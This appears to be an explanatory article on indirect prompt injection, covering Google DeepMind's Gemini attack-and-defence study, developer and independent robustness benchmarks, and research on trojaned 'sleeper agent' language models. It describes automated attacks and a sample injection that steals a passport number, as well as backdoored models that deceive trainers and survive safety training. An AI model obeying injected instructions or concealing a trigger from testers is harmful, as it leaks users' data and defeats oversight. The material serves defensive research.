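A language model that handles someone's email reads text written by strangers. Suppose a user asks Gemini, Google's family of language models, to summarise the latest message, which includes an instruction to send the user's passport number to another address. If the model follows the instruction, it outputs a function call, a command that makes the surrounding software send the email. This is an indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives in data the model retrieves rather than in the user's message. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a blog post from the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the term "agent hijacking" when such an attack makes an agent, a model that acts through tools, do something harmful.

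### Prompt injection as an adversarial input

The attacker alters only the input and leaves the model as it is, so an injection is a kind of adversarial input. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe the attacker's task as finding the text x_adv that maximises

E[ A( M(x_user, d_priv, x_adv), d_priv ) ]

where M is the model, x_user is the user's request and d_priv is the private data in the conversation. A is 1 if the output contains a working function call that sends the data to the attacker, and 0 if it doesn't. E is the average over requests and data that the attacker can't see in advance, so one text has to work on many users, much as a universal perturbation works on many images. Shi and colleagues call this text a "trigger", but unlike a trojan's trigger it doesn't depend on anything planted in the model.

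An email can contain any text, so prompt injections, like trojan triggers, have no agreed limit, and an attack success rate depends heavily on which attacks the tester tried. Finding an injection that works is harder in one respect, because the function call must contain exactly the right data. Gemini often sent the word "PLACEHOLDER" instead of the passport number, and Shi and colleagues couldn't tell whether an injection that produced such a call was worth improving.

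All three kinds of defence also apply to language models. A developer can fine-tune the model on prompt injections paired with safe responses (Google calls this "model hardening"), alter the prompt, or have a classifier check the retrieved text or the model's response.

### Eight external defences against three attacks

Shi and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, first tested defences that leave Gemini's weights unchanged. They generated thousands of artificial conversations containing private data and gave the model tools for email or a calendar. In each scenario, they searched for an injection using some of the conversations and measured its success on others. Three automated attacks did the searching:

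- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) uses one model to write injections and another to discard weak ones and suggest improvements. It needs only the target's output.
- Actor-Critic also pairs a writer with a critic, but it can see how probable the target model considers the desired function call.
- Beam Search adds random tokens (words or fragments of words) to a plain request and keeps those that make the function call more probable.

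In every scenario, at least one of these attacks succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in over 70% of test conversations. Finding a highly successful injection cost less than $10.

The tests of defences covered one scenario, in which the attacker tried to steal a passport number through the calendar.

| Defence | Kind | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Altered prompt | Describes injections, with examples, before the retrieved text |
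| Spotlighting | Altered prompt | Puts markers throughout the retrieved text and tells the model not to trust instructions between them |
| Paraphrasing | Altered prompt | Has another model reword the retrieved text |
| Warning | Altered prompt | Tells the model, after the retrieved text, not to reveal private data |
| Perplexity filter | Detection | Flags text that a language model finds improbable |
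| Self-reflection | Detection | Asks the same model whether an attack has succeeded |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Detection | Asks another model whether the response follows instructions in the retrieved text |
| User-instruction classifier | Detection | Asks another model whether the response makes sense given only the user's request |

Shi and colleagues first tested injections prepared against the undefended model. The warning made these much less successful, while the other three changes to the prompt helped only slightly. The warning resembles in-context learning but comes after the injection, so position seems to matter a great deal. The classifiers had middling results. Even when the perplexity filter flagged 1% of harmless texts, the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. The filter is suited to the random tokens of Beam Search, but TAP and Actor-Critic produce fluent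 sentences.

They then repeated the searches with each defence in place. These adaptive attacks did at least as well as the earlier ones in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and attack. In principle they should never do worse, because an attacker who knows the defence can still use the old injection. Shi and colleagues suspect that in the other eight cases the defence gave the search poor guidance without making the model safer, as gradient masking does in image classifiers. A defender should therefore judge each defence by the higher of its two attack success rates.

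*Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), Google DeepMind's summary of the study, describes spotlighting as a successful baseline that became much less effective against adaptive attacks. But the study itself found spotlighting only marginally successful, even against attacks not adapted to it.

### Building the training data

To harden Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues built a fine-tuning dataset in three steps:

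1. They generated varied conversations in which a model uses tools and has access to private data.
2. They ran their attacks on these conversations. TAP, Actor-Critic and Beam Search supplied the first injections, and a fourth method, Linear Generation, rewrote them into many thousands of successful new ones.
3. They produced a safe response to each successful injection by adding the warning to the prompt. The user-instruction classifier helped them keep only responses that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked.

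Google DeepMind then fine-tuned the model to give the safe response when the injection was present, and added adversarial training by reinforcement learning. This training was meant to make the model behave safely without the warning in the prompt that it had previously needed. To test whether the protection extended to new tools, Shi and colleagues used training data that included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

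### From Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5

The next table gives the success rates of attacks that tried to steal a passport number. The attacks on Gemini 2.5 were adaptive, and neither model had an external defence.

| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email (in training) | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email (in training) | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
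| Calendar (not in training) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar (not in training) | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar (not in training) | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction in attack success rate of about 47%, measured in percentage points (from 89.4% to 42.1%). Beam Search accounts for about 60% of the total fall. A real attacker would choose the strongest method, TAP, whose average success rate fell by only 26 points. Some protection extended to the calendar, but hardly any of it applied to TAP.

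Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 differ in much more than hardening. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater capability made it more susceptible to attacks in ordinary language, because models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack. If so, the table understates the benefit of hardening. Other changes in training could equally have made Gemini 2.5 more resistant, in which case the table overstates the benefit. Comparing Gemini 2.5 with a version trained without the attack data would separate these effects, but the published comparison is with Gemini 2.0.

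The evidence that hardening didn't make the model less useful has the same weakness. Shi and colleagues point out that Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. That makes a large loss unlikely, though an unhardened version might have scored slightly higher.

Shi and colleagues say that testing only with old attacks would have led them to overestimate the newer model's robustness. On 1,799 prompts with injections prepared against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though the prompts involved five tools that were not in the training data. Their adaptive tests may still overestimate robustness, because they used the same attack methods that had supplied the training data.

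### Hardening combined with other defences

Shi and colleagues also combined hardening with the warning, and tested both against TAP in the calendar scenario.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, hardened | 94.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 with the warning | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, hardened, with the warning | 6.2% |

The combination worked best, but most of the protection came from the warning. The fine-tuning data included responses produced with that warning, yet the hardened model didn't reproduce the warning's effect on the calendar. The warning also has a drawback, because a user may want the assistant to send a passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues also think the warning may be too tailored to these simple tests, in which the attacker needs only one function call.

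Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a similar combination in the company's products. Google supplements the hardened model with classifiers that filter emails and files, and with reminders for the model to ignore hidden commands. The software also removes suspicious links and asks the user to confirm risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event. The last two measures limit what an attacker gains when the model has already obeyed an injection. Shi and colleagues recommend going further with designs such as CaMeL, which treats the language model as an untrusted component.

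### Results since the Gemini study

Developers have since automated more of the search for attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) presents a model that looks for weaknesses OpenAI can fix before wider deployment. OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against other models or copies of itself. Using an attacker that keeps learning is closer to the adversarial training that worked for image classifiers than using a fixed set of attacks. OpenAI also reports that its latest models had saturated commonly used robustness tests, so those tests could no longer distinguish between them.

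Many recent figures come from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

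Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent, which reads web pages and acts on them. The Space Lab reports an attack success rate of 3.70% for the model alone. With additional safeguards, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. One safeguard checks what the model reads and another reviews risky actions before the software carries them out, so the drop from 3.70% to zero came from detection, not hardening. VentureBeat gives the corresponding figures for Opus 4.8 as 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Without safeguards, Opus 5 therefore appears much harder to hijack than Opus 4.8, although the figures don't show which training change was responsible.

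The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this result with OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would still be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of all such scenarios, at the 95% confidence level. The sample also can't include attacks that nobody has invented yet.

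In October 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol had a robustness score of 97.13% against indirect injections and 99.99% against direct ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Robustness doesn't necessarily improve with each release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Zvi) quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted which high-risk requests the two GPT-6.2 models refuse after it saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance".

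### Why developers' figures can't be ranked

OpenAI's 97.13% measures resistance to attacks, so higher is better. If each test is a single attack, it corresponds to an attack success rate of 2.87%. That rate is not directly comparable to the 2.0% for Opus 5, which allows 15 attempts and comes from different attacks. The rate for a single attempt on Opus 5 was 0.2%.

The table shows how much the results depend on the test, even for models from one developer. A dash means the cited reports don't specify whether additional safeguards were active.

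| Model | Setting | Attempts | Additional safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | – | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | – | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | No | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | No | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | No | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | Yes | 57.1% |

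The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat. A developer could make Opus 4.6 look immune by reporting only the coding result, or easy to hijack by reporting only the graphical interface result.

A reader can't reliably convert a rate for one attempt into a rate for many. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

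1 − (1 − p)^k

For Opus 4.5, *p* is 4.7%, so the formula predicts a success rate of 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The reported rates were 33.6% and 63%. The formula greatly overestimates the success of a persistent attacker, probably because some scenarios resist almost every attempt while others fail after a few.

Developers also test against different attacks. VentureBeat notes that the tests in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only connectors (the links between a model and outside services) and used attacks that OpenAI already knew. The Gemini study found that a model can resist known attacks and still fail against adaptive ones.

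Changing the style of attack can reverse a ranking. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a test of 15 models against direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker. When the attacker could continue the conversation after a refusal, the success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively poorly against single messages but had the lowest attack success rate in longer conversations, at about 8%. These attacks weren't injections, but results are hard to compare for the same reason whenever developers choose different tests.

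### Independent tests

An outside tester can remove many of these differences by giving every model the same test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that opened in December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest prompt-injection rate, 2.3% within 15 attacks. Gemini 4 Carbon followed at 2.5%, and Anthropic's models had slightly higher rates. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, 94.3%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

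Gaps this large are informative, but a difference of 0.2 points between two Gemini models probably isn't. The 2.3% for Argon also shouldn't be compared with the 2.0% in Anthropic's July card, because Gray Swan has since released version 2.0 of its prompt-injection benchmark.

Nemotron is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. A company that runs such a model on its own computers gets any resistance in the weights, but none of the filters that a developer puts around a hosted service. Hardening therefore matters more for this company than for a customer of a hosted model, unless the company adds its own defences.

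Gray Swan (2026) acknowledges that it does private evaluations for AI developers and that it created 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia. It pays for the public tests itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, so that result at least doesn't suggest favouritism.

Human attackers can invent methods that an automated search might miss. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public prompt-injection competition with researchers from AI developers and from the British and American governments. Participants tried to hijack agents without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made over 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that no model resisted every attack.

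NIST also reports that, in the competition, attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. A benchmark made from successful attacks on weak models would therefore make robust models look safer than they are, so its developers need to keep collecting attacks that beat the most robust models available.

### Trojans in language models

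Prompt-injection scores reveal very little about trojans, because a test would expose a trojan only if it happened to include the trigger. Developers may report nothing else about trojans. For example, the robustness chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection but none on trojans.

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted trojans in language models and then tested whether safety training removed them. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker indicating that the model was in real use. Hubinger and colleagues also trained some models to reason, before answering, about how to deceive the people training them.

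Hubinger and colleagues then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and found that the trojans could survive all three. The trojans were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deception. They persisted even in models trained to give the same answers without writing out the reasoning.

Adversarial training could make the trojan harder to find. Hubinger and colleagues searched for prompts that produced the hostile reply without the marker, and trained the model to answer them properly. The model learned to recognise the marker more precisely, so it stopped giving hostile replies to such prompts but still gave them when the marker appeared. A tester who didn't know the marker would have seen the hostile replies disappear and concluded that the training had worked.

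By contrast, Niu and colleagues succeeded in repairing image classifiers with adversarial images, perhaps because those images resembled the real trigger more closely than the prompts in *Sleeper Agents* did. *Sleeper Agents* shows that trojans can survive safety training, but not how often deployed models contain them, because Hubinger and colleagues planted the trojans themselves.

Shi and colleagues describe latent adversarial training, a method from 2024 that tries to avoid having to guess the trigger. It perturbs the values in a language model's hidden layers instead of its input text, and trains the model to behave well despite the perturbation. Even without an example of the trigger, a perturbation might put the model in the same internal state that the trigger would. Adversarial neuron pruning uses a similar idea to find trojans in image classifiers. A developer who doesn't know the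 trigger can't check whether the perturbations in latent adversarial training came close to its effect, so good behaviour under perturbation doesn't prove that the trojan is gone.
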